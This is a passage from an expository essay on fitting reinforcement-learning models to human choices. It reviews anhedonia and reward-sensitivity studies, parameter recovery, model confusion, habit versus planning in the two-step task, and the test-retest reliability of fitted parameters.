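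These comparisons are less decisive than the factor of 20 suggests, because they only compare one kind of difference with the other. Neither kind did better than a model with no difference between the groups by more than a factor of 3, which is weak evidence. Together, the two figures imply that a difference in learning rate between depressed and healthy people was at least six times less likely than no difference. The evidence against slow learning is therefore fairly good, but the evidence that depressed people as a group valued the money less is weak. Huys and colleagues suspect that their method penalized the extra parameters too heavily. The correlation with anhedonia across the whole sample is better evidence for lower sensitivity.

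That correlation could still be a side effect of the trade-off in the table above. The estimates of sensitivity and learning rate had a correlation of −0.41, which Huys and colleagues attribute at least partly to each parameter making up for errors in the other. When they removed from the sensitivity estimates whatever the learning rates could predict, the link with anhedonia survived. They also used the fitted model to simulate the full dataset of 392 sessions 70 times, and refitted the model each time. The median p-value was 0.04 for the link between anhedonia and sensitivity and 0.71 for the link with the learning rate. The trade-off alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the finding. But half of the simulated datasets gave a p-value of 0.04 or more for the link with sensitivity, so a repeat of the same size could easily miss the effect.

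### Later studies of anhedonia

Brown, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Disruptions in Individuals With Depression and Sensitivity to Symptom Change*, found something close to the reverse. They studied 69 people with depression and 32 without, who had to learn which of two symbols more often led to the larger payment. Among the depressed participants, those with more anhedonia had a lower learning rate and a higher "outcome sensitivity". Neither link appeared when the analysis included the people without depression. The size of the link with learning rate is also hard to judge, because the reported estimate of −0.14 lies outside its own 95% interval of −0.12 to −0.03.

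Twenty-eight of the depressed participants then had 12 weeks of cognitive behavioral therapy. Those whose symptoms improved most tended to show the largest increases in learning rate, as one would expect if slow learning were part of the problem. But the 90% interval for this association, 0.001 to 0.41, barely excluded zero.

Sahni, Frey and McCabe (2025), in *Anhedonia is associated with computational impairments in reward and effort learning*, used pictures instead of money. In one block, 155 people aged 16 to 25 learned which of two shapes more often led to a photograph of a puppy rather than an adult dog. In another, they learned which shape required less key-pressing. The best model had only a learning rate and a temperature. Anhedonia was correlated with a slightly higher temperature in both blocks, at about 0.16, but neither correlation was significant after correction for the number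 of tests. Anhedonia was not significantly correlated with the learning rates.

Sahni and colleagues interpret the higher temperature as a tendency to explore too much. But participants with more anhedonia also said they liked the puppy pictures less, and a model that treats puppies as equally rewarding for everyone can represent that weaker liking only as noise. The key-pressing block partly tests this explanation. Every trial there ended with a puppy, so indifference to puppies gave participants no reason to choose differently between the shapes. The higher temperature in that block therefore suggests noisy choice or not minding the effort. However, the two correlations came from different anhedonia questionnaires, so they are hard to compare.

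Sahni and colleagues also tried models with an outcome sensitivity parameter, but none won the comparison. If that parameter simply multiplied the reward, those models could not have won, because the temperature already had the same effect on choices and the comparison penalized extra parameters. The parameter's absence from the best model would then be no evidence that people valued the pictures equally.

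The largest of these newer studies, *Anhedonic Traits Do Not Impair Performance in a 3-Arm Bandit Task* (Ramaswamy, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), found no evidence that anhedonia is linked to reward sensitivity or learning rate. It screened 1,000 people online and selected 111 with high anhedonia and 95 with very little. Each made 200 choices among three options whose chances of winning and losing tokens drifted over time. Average reward sensitivity was 5.9 in the anhedonic group and 5.5 in the other, and the average learning rates for rewards were 0.48 and 0.45. For each of the four parameters estimated, the data were between 3 and 6 times more likely if the groups did not differ than if they did. The study could have missed a small effect, since it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference was at least 0.39 standard deviations.

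Ramaswamy and colleagues left out β, partly to keep valuation distinct from noise, but omitting it can't do that because the sensitivities then absorb the noise. However, their model has separate sensitivities for wins and losses. General noise would lower both, while indifference to reward would lower only the sensitivity to wins. Neither was lower in the anhedonic group. The researchers also tried adding a lapse rate, the share of choices a person makes at random regardless of the estimates. Data can distinguish lapses from a low β because lapses keep people from choosing even a very strongly preferred option 100% of the time. People lapsed on about 2 to 3% of trials, and the groups still didn't differ reliably.

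### Do the tasks and models explain the conflict?

| Study | Reward-learning choices per person | Parameter for valuation or noise | Link with anhedonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huys and colleagues | 300 | Reward sensitivity | Lower sensitivity |
| Brown and colleagues | About 50 | Outcome sensitivity, plus a shift in the value of all outcomes | Higher sensitivity and lower learning rate, among depressed people only |
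| Sahni and colleagues | 25 | Temperature | Slightly higher temperature, but not after correction |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | 200 | Separate sensitivities for wins and losses | None found |

Some of the disagreement is only about names, because lower sensitivity and higher temperature both mean a lower product of ρ and β. The result of Sahni and colleagues, though weak, is therefore in the same direction as that of Huys and colleagues.

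Brown and colleagues measured something slightly different. Every choice in the reward part of their task earned money, and their outcome sensitivity describes how much better a large payment is than a small one. A separate parameter raises or lowers the value of all payments together. In principle, someone could get little value from any payment and still distinguish sharply between large and small ones. But I doubt that the definition accounts for everything.

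A low learning rate paired with a high sensitivity is what the trade-off produces when a fit is slightly wrong, and 50 choices leave little time to see learning level off. The result may therefore reflect estimation error, but this is only a suspicion, since Brown and colleagues report that they could estimate their parameters independently. They suggest instead that earlier studies had fewer people with severe anhedonia.

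The null result of Ramaswamy and colleagues is harder to explain away, because their model treats sensitivity much as Huys and colleagues' does and they had plenty of trials. In the mouth task, the chance of a reward competes with what the person thinks they saw, whereas in the token task people can rely only on past wins and losses. A weak interest in reward might show up only when something else competes with it, but none of these studies tested that. The effect may also be small, in which case some studies will find it and others won't.

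Sahni and colleagues describe an earlier meta-analysis of learning models in mood and anxiety disorders. Its conventional analysis found noisier choices in patients than in healthy people, but the difference disappeared when it used simulations to adjust for the different tasks and models. So differences in method probably explain part of the conflict over anhedonia. Showing that they explain all of it would require the same people to do several of these tasks, with comparable models fitted to each.

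### Testing the method on simulated people

Researchers can at least use parameter recovery, the simulation test mentioned earlier, to check whether their fitting procedure would find the right parameter values if the model were true. In an example from Wilson and Collins, 1,000 simulated players with known parameters each made 1,000 choices between the machines that pay out 20% and 80% of the time. The procedure recovered both parameters fairly well overall, and worked best when β was between 1 and 10.

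Wilson and Collins found that the learning rate was harder to recover when β fell outside the range from 1 to 10. Once a player has learned the odds, the two estimates are near 0.8 and 0.2. With a β of 10, the player then picks the worse machine two or three times in 1,000 choices. With a β of 20, this happens about once in 160,000 choices, so a β of 20 can't be told apart from a β of 30 in any realistic dataset. With a β near zero, the player chooses almost at random regardless of the estimates, so the choices contain hardly any information about the learning rate.

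Noise can hide preferences as well as learning rates. Robinson and Chase simulated people who chose 100 times between a sure 50 cents and a 50% chance of a dollar. Those with a low temperature (little noise in their choices) chose according to their attitude to risk. Those with a high temperature took the gamble about half the time, whatever their attitude. A researcher who ignored temperature could conclude that a noisy group of patients was closer to neutral about risk than a consistent group of healthy people.

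Patients rarely make 1,000 choices. Uncertainty shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of choices, so an estimate from 25 choices is about six times less precise than one from 1,000. A short learning task can be worse than this rule implies, because it may end before the estimates level off.

Researchers usually report recovery as the correlation between the true and fitted values. This correlation depends on how widely the simulated people vary, even when the method is equally accurate. If the fitting error has a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is 0.95 when the true values have a standard deviation of 3, but only 0.71 when theirs is 1. Wilson and Collins therefore recommend simulating the range of values found in real participants. They also recommend plotting the results, since a method that always returned half the true value would still have a perfect correlation.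 If the true parameters were independent but the fitted ones are correlated, the parameters are trading off against each other.

Huys, Brown and Ramaswamy and their colleagues all use hierarchical priors, which pull each person's estimate toward a group average, more strongly when the person's own data are weak. Suppose the average sensitivity is 4, people vary around it with a standard deviation of 1, and one person's choices alone suggest a value of 2. The combined estimate is 3 if that value has a standard error of 1, and 2.4 if the standard error is 0.5. This pull toward the average prevents a few unlucky choices from producing absurd estimates, but it makes unusual people look more ordinary than they are.

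When researchers compare groups, a single average for everyone pulls the estimates for patients and healthy people together, while a separate average for each group can make the groups look more different than their choices warrant. Ramaswamy and colleagues estimated separate averages and still found no reliable difference, which makes their null result somewhat more convincing.

Their recovery was also good, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.97 for reward sensitivity and 0.79 to 0.85 for the reward learning rate. But good recovery in one task doesn't guarantee good recovery in another. In *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, Pike, Board and colleagues (2026) recovered reward sensitivity with a correlation of only 0.459 in a modified version of the mouth task that involved no learning.

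### What recovery takes for granted

Wilson and Collins describe even successful recovery as a best case, because the simulated choices come from the same model that the researcher then fits. Real choices come from a mind that is probably much more complicated. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' study, participants switched to another option about 70% of the time after a loss, while simulated players given the participants' own fitted parameters switched about 83% of the time. The correlation of 0.97 describes how well the method would measure people who behaved like the model, but these participants reacted to losses differently. Researchers can also simulate choices to build a confusion matrix, which shows whether they would pick the right model, but only among the models they have thought of.

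Recovery also assumes that the experimenter's reward is the person's reward. A simulated player responds to points or money because the researcher programmed it to. Real participants may have other aims, like the people in Molinaro and Collins's study who seemed to find picking the better option rewarding in itself. Someone doing the mouth task might take pride in accuracy and not care much about the roughly $5 that participants typically earned. They would report what they saw, with little reason to lean toward the better-paid answer. The model would give them a low reward sensitivity, as it would someone who had lost interest in all rewards. Parameter recovery could work perfectly for both people without revealing this difference.

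A low reward sensitivity (ρ) also doesn't have to mean less pleasure. Huys and colleagues cite several studies in which people's anhedonia scores had no direct relation to how pleasant they found a sugar solution. They regard ρ as a measure of wanting, meaning how strongly past rewards influence later choices, and suggest that ρ may fall because each reward has less impact when it arrives.

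## When two models of the chooser fit equally well

A fitted learning rate only describes how a person learns if the rest of the model is roughly right. Suppose someone keeps playing a slot machine through a string of losses. They may still think it is the better machine, or they may just tend to repeat earlier choices. If the model has no term for repetition, the fitted learning rate will reflect both, and the estimate can be badly wrong even if it looks precise.

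Researchers usually fit several models and keep the one that fits best. They can test this procedure with the confusion matrix mentioned earlier.

### Five ways to play two slot machines

Wilson and Collins build a confusion matrix for five models of someone playing the machines that pay out 20% and 80% of the time:

| Model | How the player chooses | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random | At random, perhaps favoring one machine | 1 |
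| Win-stay, lose-shift | Usually stays after a win and switches after a loss | 1 |
| Learning | Learns each machine's value and applies the softmax rule | 2 |
| Repetition | Favors the machine they have played most lately, whatever it paid | 2 |
| Learning and repetition | Combines the previous two | 4 |

To fill in the first row of the matrix, they simulate a random player making 1,000 choices, fit all five models to those choices and note which fits best. They do this 100 times with different parameter values, then repeat the process for the other four models. Each row shows how often each of the five models fit best on data from one particular model. With a perfect procedure, every model would fit its own data best 100% of the time.

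Extra parameters almost always improve the fit a little, so the comparison needs a penalty for them. Wilson and Collins use the Bayesian information criterion, and the model with the lowest score wins:

score = (number of parameters) × ln(number of choices) − 2 × log-likelihood

With 1,000 choices, each parameter adds 6.9 points to the penalty, so the four-parameter model scores better than the random model only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 10.4.

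The procedure classified every random player correctly, but it picked the right model for only 30% of the players who both learned and repeated. Much of this error comes from noisy choices, because Wilson and Collins drew β from a distribution in which 63% of values are below 1. A player with a β of 0.5 who has learned the odds picks the better machine only 57% of the time, so they look almost the same as a random player with a 57% bias toward that machine. When Wilson and Collins added 1 to every β, and to the matching parameter for repetition, the models became much easier to tell apart. The simulated players should therefore be about as noisy as the real participants, as with parameter recovery.

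An observer who confused these two players would misjudge what they value. The player with a β of 0.5 slightly prefers the machine that pays more, while the random player is indifferent to the payouts.

### Reading the matrix in the other direction

The confusion matrix gives the chance that model B fits best when model A produced the data. A researcher with real data sees that B fits best and wants to know the chance that A produced the data. Wilson and Collins calculate this with Bayes' rule and call the result the inversion matrix.

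The share of a given kind of player that the procedure recognizes can differ a lot from how often that label is correct. With 100 simulated players of each kind, the procedure recognized all 100 random players, but only 54% of the players it labeled random were random. This implies that it also gave the label to about 85 of the other 400. For the model with both learning and repetition, it found only 30 of the 100 players, but the label was right 97% of the time because the procedure hardly ever applied it to anyone else.

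These percentages assume that all five kinds of player are equally common. If 5% of real players chose at random and the other four kinds were equally common, a "random" label would be right only about 20% of the time.

The best-fitting model can also miss what matters most about a person's behavior. Wilson and Collins describe an example by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues, who simulated a player learning only from rewards in a game where the better option changes partway through. The repetition model fitted this player's choices better than win-stay, lose-shift did, because the choices came in long runs. But the repetition model ignores rewards, so it can't reproduce the player's switch to the new better option. An observer who trusted the fit would wrongly conclude that the player didn't care about rewards. Wilson and Collins therefore recommend simulating the best-fitting model to check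 that it reproduces the participants' behavior.

### Repetition that looks like optimism

Many studies have reported a positivity bias in learning, meaning that people have a higher learning rate for outcomes that are better than expected than for outcomes that are worse. Kentaro Katahira showed in 2018 that perseveration can produce the same pattern in people who learn equally from both, so the pattern does not necessarily reflect optimism.

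Suppose a player values both machines at 0.5, has a learning rate of 0.4 for all outcomes and has a β of 3. A win on the left machine raises the player's estimate of it to 0.7, and a loss lowers it to 0.3. The softmax rule multiplies the difference between the two machines, 0.2 or −0.2, by 3 to give 0.6 or −0.6, so the player repeats the choice 65% of the time after a win and 35% after a loss. If a habit also adds 0.3 in favor of the player's last choice, the totals become 0.9 and −0.3, and the repeat rates rise to 71% and 43%.

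A researcher whose model has no habit term must explain these choices by the estimates alone. If β is still 3, a total of 0.9 means that the win raised the estimate by 0.3, so the learning rate for wins is 0.6. A total of −0.3 means that the loss lowered the estimate by only 0.1, so the learning rate for losses is 0.2. The player seems to learn three times as fast from wins as from losses.

This mistake also leads the observer to attribute false beliefs to the player. Under the mistaken model, with learning rates of 0.6 and 0.2, the player's estimate for a machine that pays out half the time would average 0.75. The observer might then try to help by telling the player the true odds, but the player's actual estimates already average 0.5, so this would probably change nothing.

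Longer sequences of choices can separate the two explanations. A player with a single learning rate of 0.4 keeps 60% of the old estimate after every outcome. A player with rates of 0.6 and 0.2 keeps 40% after a win and 80% after a loss, so an earlier win affects the current estimate more if a loss followed it than if another win did. A habit doesn't create this dependence, because outcomes don't affect it.

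*Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning* (Sugawara and Katahira, 2021) tested a hybrid model with two learning rates and a habit term. The habit builds up from past choices the way value builds up from rewards. A decay rate between 0 and 1 determines how far back choices still affect the habit, and at 1 only the latest choice counts.

The first tests used simulated players. Some had a strong habit and a learning rate of 0.5 for all outcomes, and fitting a model without a habit term to their choices produced a false positivity bias. Others had no habit but learned more from either good or bad outcomes. For these players, fitting a model with a habit term and a single learning rate produced false perseveration when they learned more from good outcomes, and a false tendency to avoid repeating choices when they learned more from bad ones.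 The hybrid model recovered the true pattern in each case.

They then ran an online experiment, with 143 people in each of two conditions. In the first, people saw only the outcome of the option they chose. There was a clear positivity bias under the model without a habit term, and it remained when the researchers added a habit based on the latest choice alone (p = 0.03). It disappeared when the habit could also depend on earlier choices (p = 0.59). In the second condition, people also saw the outcome of the option they didn't choose. Under the simpler models, they appeared to learn more from whatever supported their choice, but this bias also disappeared with the longer habit. So even when perseveration is the right explanation and the model includes it, a positivity bias can look like the better explanation if the influence of past choices fades too quickly in the model.

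Sugawara and Katahira also reanalyzed two published datasets. In the first, with 20 people in each condition, the positivity bias vanished when people saw only their own outcomes. When they saw both outcomes, the bias in favor of the chosen option shrank but remained significant (p = 0.03), so Sugawara and Katahira's claim that the data don't support asymmetric learning seems too strong for that condition. In the second dataset, 16 people had learned faster from bad outcomes than from good ones, and fitting the hybrid model gave the same result. These people showed almost no perseveration, perhaps because forced choices in the experiment interrupted their habits.

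When a person's values are unknown, an observer who ignores habit can mistake repetition for a strong preference. Suppose someone likes apples and cake equally but has a habit that contributes 3 in favor of whatever they ate the day before, so they repeat the previous day's choice 95% of the time. Over two weeks, the observer has a better than even chance of seeing them eat the same food every day, and would then infer a strong liking for it. Over a year, the person would switch about 17 times and eat roughly equal amounts of both. More data helps, but only if the observer looks at the order of the choices as well as the totals. The habit also makes the person likely to repeat an option they like slightly less, which violates the condition under which Skalse and Abate found it safe to assume Boltzmann rationality.

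### Learning rates that change

Adding a habit term doesn't always remove the positivity bias. Harada (2020), in *Learning From Success or Failure*, studied 113 students who each made 100 choices among four decks of cards. Two decks paid $100 per choice but often cost $250, and lost money on average. The other two paid $50 per choice with smaller losses, and made money on average.

Harada's first model had separate learning rates for good and bad surprises and added a fixed bonus to the value of whichever deck the student had just chosen. The fit still showed a positivity bias. The bonus doesn't fade from a deck that the student stops choosing, so it represents a different kind of habit from Sugawara and Katahira's. With a single learning rate, the bonus would be equivalent to an extra reward for every choice, which makes it hard to tell whether it represents a habit or a liking for the deck.

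The second model let the learning rates change after each outcome:

new learning rate = η × |prediction error| + (1 − η) × old learning rate

Here η determines how strongly the latest surprise affects the learning rate, and it can differ for good and bad surprises. A large surprise can make the student learn faster for a while. With this change, the average learning rates for good and bad surprises were almost identical (p = 0.94).

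The two models also led to opposite conclusions about which students did well. Under the first model, students who learned more from good surprises earned less, and those who learned more from bad surprises earned more. Under the second, both relationships reversed, although the reversed relationship for good surprises was only marginally significant. A teacher who wanted to help the students play better would give opposite advice depending on the model.

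The students' choices didn't show which model to use, since the first fit 55 students better and the second fit 54 better. Harada suggests that people may switch between the two ways of learning. But an even split would also be likely if the task couldn't distinguish the models, and simulating both to build a confusion matrix would help to decide between these explanations. Neither model allows for some students enjoying a $100 win enough to put up with the losses. If they did, part of what looks like a learning bias would be a preference.

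### Optimistic or rational updating

Khalid, Morlaas and colleagues (2025) had more success telling rival models apart in *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating*. They asked 123 people in France to estimate the risk of 40 misfortunes, such as tooth decay, for themselves and for someone similar. Participants then saw how common each misfortune was and estimated their own risk again.

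Eight of the twelve models assumed that people revise their estimates in proportion to their error, and several of these allowed for optimism. In the main optimistic model, a person corrects a share S + A of the error after good news and S − A after bad news. Across the sample, S averaged 0.39 and A averaged 0.07. With these averages, someone who learned that the true rate was 30% would lower a risk estimate of 40% by 4.6 points but raise an estimate of 20% by only 3.2.

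The other four models used Bayes' rule, and they show why an apparent bias can be reasonable. Suppose someone puts their own risk at 20% and other people's at 40%, then learns that the true rate is 30%. Under the first set of models, this is bad news because 30% is more than 20%. But the person had overestimated the risk for others. If they keep the same ratio between their own odds and other people's, their estimate of their own risk should fall to about 14%. An observer who considered only the first set of models would think the person had ignored bad news.

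Khalid and colleagues found that the optimistic model fitted best for people tested before or after the pandemic, and they estimated that it described 77% of them. During the pandemic, a Bayesian model without a bias fitted best. They then simulated data from each of their twelve models and fitted all twelve to each dataset. For nearly all the models, including both winners, this reliably identified the model that had generated the data. The method is therefore unlikely to have mistaken optimistic people for rational ones.

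The task has some advantages over a choice between two machines. Each answer is a number, which carries more information than a single choice. A general reluctance to change one's mind would shrink the response to good and bad news in the same proportion, so it couldn't create a bias.

The result for the pandemic is less clear than the matrix. The winning model described an estimated 43% of people tested then, so other models may describe more than half of them. When Khalid and colleagues applied the optimistic model to everyone, they still found some optimism during the pandemic, though less than at other times. They also couldn't test models in which people gradually accumulate evidence, because they hadn't recorded response times.

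Confusing the two kinds of updating would recreate the bicycle problem. Someone who turns down insurance because they underestimate the risk could look like someone who doesn't much value the protection.

### Planning or habit in the two-step task

*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) presents a task designed to separate planning from habit. In each round, a person picks one of two symbols. One symbol leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue screen 30% of the time, and the other does the reverse. On the second screen, the person chooses again and may win a reward, with odds that drift over time.

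Suppose someone picks the symbol that usually leads to pink, but lands on blue and wins. Someone acting from habit will tend to pick the same symbol again because a reward followed it, while a planner will tend to switch because the other symbol is more likely to lead to blue. Researchers call the first strategy model-free and the second model-based, and they estimate a person's mix of the two as a weight from 0 (pure habit) to 1 (pure planning).

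Daw and colleagues found that people's choices reflected both. The median weight was 0.39 among the original 17 participants and 0.27 in a later study of 206. But Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task*, turned the instructions into a story that explained why the unusual transitions happened, which raised the median weight to 0.76 and 0.79 in two versions of the task, with 45 participants in total. Hare and Feher da Silva (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, argue that people mainly plan, and that many plan with a mistaken idea of how the task works.

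Their simulations show how such a planner can look habitual. One group had a learning rate of 0.8 after common transitions and 0.2 after rare ones. A win after a common transition makes these planners more likely to repeat their first choice, and a win after a rare transition makes them more likely to switch. With equal learning rates, the two effects would roughly cancel. Here the first is about four times as strong, so on average a win makes repetition more likely, which is the usual sign of habit. Another group wrongly believed that one of the first symbols was unlucky and halved the value of whatever followed. The standard analysis classified both groups as partly planning and partly habitual.

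Feher da Silva and Hare also found evidence of mistaken planning in real people. In the spaceship version of the task, different first-stage pictures could have the same meaning. A habit should be tied to the picture a person chose before a reward, so the reward should affect later choices less when the picture changed. Instead, the effect was about the same.

In *Model-free decision making resists improved instructions and is enhanced by stimulus-response associations*, Luna, Vadillo and Luque (2023) dispute the conclusion that habit has little influence. They confirmed that the improved instructions strengthen planning, but rewards still made people more likely to repeat their first choice. This effect was stronger when each option always appeared in the same place on the screen. One would expect that difference if people were learning to press a particular key, and it is hard to explain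 by misunderstanding, since people received good instructions in both cases.

Conversely, strategies without planning can look like planning in some versions of the two-step task, as *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) showed in simulations. People who can plan may also not do so in this task. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* found no sign of planning in the task in either patients with brain damage or healthy people, although patients with damage to one region did show planning problems in a more complex board game.

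The difference between habit and mistaken planning matters a lot to an observer trying to infer values. A habitual choice may have little to do with what the person wants now, so the observer should give it little weight. A mistaken planner pursues something they want by a route they wrongly expect to work, so their choice is good evidence about their values if the observer knows what they believe. Explaining the task would help the planner but might not help the person acting from habit.

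A confusion matrix built from habit, planning and mixtures of the two could have been perfect without revealing any of this, because none of those models describes a planner who misunderstands the task. In an essay also called *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task*, Feher da Silva and Hare recall that they were studying habits, and hadn't set out to question the standard models, when they noticed that rewards had negative effects on people's choices. Neither habit nor correct planning could explain those effects, so the researchers began to suspect that their participants had misunderstood the task.

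## Stability over time and agreement across tasks

Suppose a psychiatrist fits a learning model to a patient's choices and estimates a reward sensitivity of 3. If that number describes the patient, and the patient hasn't changed, repeating the task two weeks later should give a number close to 3. If it describes how much rewards in general matter to the patient, a different task should lead to a similar conclusion. Researchers can check both predictions without knowing anyone's true values.

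### Comparing two sessions

Test–retest reliability is the agreement between estimates from the same people on different occasions. Researchers often report it as an intraclass correlation (ICC). To calculate one, they divide the variation in the estimates into lasting differences between people (P), a shift in the average between sessions (S), and everything else, including estimation error (E). The ICC has two common forms:

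consistency ICC = P / (P + E)

absolute-agreement ICC = P / (P + S + E)

Suppose three people have reward sensitivities of 1, 2 and 3 in the first session. The results then depend on how their second session compares:

| Second session | Ordinary correlation | Consistency ICC | Absolute-agreement ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 2, 4, 6 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.46 |

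Consistency is enough to identify which patients respond least to reward, but a researcher testing whether a drug has changed a patient's sensitivity must also account for the shift in the average.

Estimation error limits both forms, because it adds to E even if nobody changes. If the errors vary as much as the true values do, a perfectly stable parameter has an ICC of only 0.5. Parameter recovery gives a rough estimate of the highest possible ICC, which is about the square of the correlation between true and recovered values if the errors in the two sessions are independent. For a recovery correlation of 0.9, the maximum is 0.81. For the correlation of 0.459 that Pike and colleagues found for reward sensitivity in their version of the mouth task, it is only 0.21.

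Like a recovery correlation, an ICC is also lower when the people tested are very alike, because P is then small.

### Five tasks, two weeks apart

Pike and colleagues recruited 548 adults in the UK, who did five tasks online in a session of about 70 minutes:

- choosing among four doors whose chances of a gain or a loss drifted over time
- accepting or rejecting offers of points for sorting digits into odd and even
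- choosing between slot machines with steady or variable payouts
- choosing between a sure amount and a 50–50 gamble
- judging which way a cloud of dots was moving, when one answer paid more often than the other

The last is the version of the mouth task mentioned above. For each task, the researchers fitted five models and kept the best one. The selected models had 18 parameters in total, and simulations recovered nearly all of them well.

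Two weeks later, 115 people did everything again. The average reliability was 0.426 when Pike and colleagues fitted the two sessions separately and 0.635 when they fitted both in one joint model. On the scale they use, the first is fair and the second is good.

Three of the four parameters from the dots task had a reliability of zero whichever method the researchers used, so the other 15 parameters would have to average about 0.76 in the joint model to produce the overall figure. Poor recovery can explain at most one of these zeros, because reward sensitivity was the only parameter in that task that was recovered poorly in simulations. One possible reason for the zeros is that the winning model still contained a learning rate, although the researchers had told participants which answer was rewarded more often, which left them little to learn.

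The correlation between sessions rises from 0.426 to 0.635 because the joint model accounts for the uncertainty in each person's estimates. Separate fits give each person one estimate per session, and the errors in those estimates weaken the correlation. The joint model instead estimates the correlation between the underlying values. If a third of the variance in each session's estimates were error, for example, underlying values with a correlation of 0.64 would produce estimates with a correlation of about 0.43. If the model is right, the higher figure is therefore the better measure of how stable the trait is. But a clinician who tests a patient once has only the estimate, and the lower figure better indicates how far to trust it.

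### From no stability to almost perfect stability

Other studies reached very different conclusions. Mkrtchian, Valton and Roiser (2023), in *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters*, tested 50 healthy people twice, two weeks apart. One task resembled the four doors, and the other offered gambles adjusted to each person's preferences. Schaaf, Weidinger and colleagues (2023), in *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters*, waited five weeks between tests. They had 69 people learn which of two pictures paid more often, and 47 others do a "reversal" task in which the better option kept changing. Schurr, Reznik and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic computational phenotyping of human cognition*, had 90 people do seven tasks every week for 12 weeks.

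| Study | Task | ICCs |
|---|---|---|
| Mkrtchian and colleagues | Four-armed bandit | 0.45 to 0.63, except 0.01 for the lapse rate |
| Mkrtchian and colleagues | Gambles | 0.68 to 0.80 |
| Schaaf and colleagues | Two pictures | 0.02 to 0.52 |
| Schaaf and colleagues | Reversal | 0.01 to 0.71 |
| Schurr and colleagues | Two slot machines | 0.49 to 0.62 |
| Schurr and colleagues | Lotteries and delayed rewards | 0.90 to 0.95 |

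Part of the disagreement comes from the estimation method. When Schaaf and colleagues fitted each person's choices separately, the inverse temperature β had an ICC of 0.08 in the picture task and about 0.01 in the reversal task. When they fitted the same choices with hierarchical priors, which pull unusual estimates toward the group average, the ICCs rose to 0.42 and 0.61. Even with these priors, the learning rate for gains had an ICC of only 0.22 in the picture task and about 0.01 in the reversal task.

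This may also help explain the results of *Behavioral, computational and self-reported measures of reward and punishment sensitivity* (Vrizzi, Najar and colleagues, 2025), in which people repeated a learning task after about five months. The group averages were similar both times, but the individual parameters had low reliability. Pike and colleagues note that the study didn't use hierarchical Bayesian fitting, though the long gap could also have lowered reliability. Group averages can be stable when individual estimates aren't, because individual errors largely cancel out. Researchers may therefore learn how people in general respond to reward without learning much about any one person.

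Schurr and colleagues used a stronger kind of pull, with a model that assumes each person has a typical value and draws every weekly estimate toward it. Suppose people's typical values have a variance of 1 and their weekly estimates vary around those values with a variance of 1, so the ICC is 0.5. Moving each weekly estimate halfway toward the person's typical value cuts the weekly variance to 0.25 and raises the ICC to 0.8. This is a useful correction if the weekly differences were only estimation error, but it hides some of the change if people really changed from week to week.

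When Schurr and colleagues instead treated every session as if it came from a different person, most of the ICCs fell below 0.5. They defend the original method by simulating people whose parameters never changed. The method gave ICCs close to 1 for these simulated people, so they conclude that the lower figures for real people must reflect real variation over time. The simulation shows that the method doesn't make stable people look unstable, but they would also need to simulate people who change to find out whether it makes unstable people look stable. Mkrtchian and colleagues warn that ICCs calculated from the individual estimates of a model that links the sessions tend to be too high. They avoid this problem by estimating the correlation inside the model, as Pike and colleagues did. This raised the reliability of their learning rate for punishments from 0.63 to 0.85.

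Joint modeling doesn't always help. In Schaaf and colleagues' reversal task, it raised the ICC of the loss learning rate from 0.28 to only 0.37, and in the picture task it lowered the corresponding ICC. Chance could explain some of these differences between studies. With 47 people, an observed correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.25 to 0.69.

Schaaf and colleagues think most of the instability in their data came from the participants. Simulated players with fixed parameters had ICCs between 0.62 and 0.86 in the picture task, whereas the real participants had ICCs between 0.22 and 0.42 with the same model and fitting method. Their scores on personality questionnaires were also stable over the five weeks, with ICCs from 0.67 to 0.93, so they weren't simply answering carelessly. But real people may use a stable strategy that the model describes badly, and the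 estimates could then depend heavily on the run of wins and losses in each session.

### Stated and learned values

The table also suggests that estimates are more stable when people know what they are choosing between. Risk attitudes and patience, which researchers measure by offering stated amounts, odds and delays, did better than parameters from learning tasks in both studies that measured both. *EMOTICOM*, a battery of tests that Bland, Roiser and colleagues (2016) developed, shows the same pattern. Its measure of how strongly people discount delayed rewards had an ICC of 0.70, while its learning rates for wins and losses had ICCs of 0.15 and −0.27. (A negative ICC means that a person's two estimates resembled each other no more than two different people's did.)

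Estimates from learning tasks tend to be less stable than estimates from tasks with fixed choices, probably because luck affects what people learn. Everyone who chooses between £5 today and £10 next month faces the same choice, but in a learning task, an early run of bad luck can lead someone to avoid the better option for a long time. However, one learning rate in Schurr and colleagues' study had an ICC of 0.90, although their method may have inflated it.

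Mkrtchian and colleagues also tested whether estimates from the first session could predict choices in the second. The model gave the option a person chose an average probability of 68% in the gambling task, where guessing would give 50%, and 42% in the four-armed bandit task, where guessing would give 25%. A person's own parameters predicted their choices better than the group's average parameters did in the gambling task, but not significantly better in the bandit task. A learning parameter can therefore have a respectable ICC and still do little to improve predictions about an individual.

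Simple counts of behavior can be just as reliable as model parameters. In the bandit task, the rates at which people repeated a choice after a win, a loss or neither had ICCs of 0.46 to 0.66, about the same as the learning rates and sensitivities. *Test–Retest Reliability of Computational Parameters Versus Manifest Behavior for Decisional Flexibility* (2025), a study of psychosis, also found no advantage for model parameters. A model can still be worth using because, unlike a count, it offers an explanation of the behavior, though that explanation needs separate evidence.

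### Changed values or better strategy

People get better at tasks they repeat, and a model can represent this improvement as a change in what they value. In *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research*, Zorowitz, Karni and colleagues (2025) had 103 people play a game in which robots pass through a scanner. For each robot, the player either presses a key to repair it or does nothing. A colored light shows whether the player stands to win or lose points, and the right response leads to the better outcome 80% of the time.

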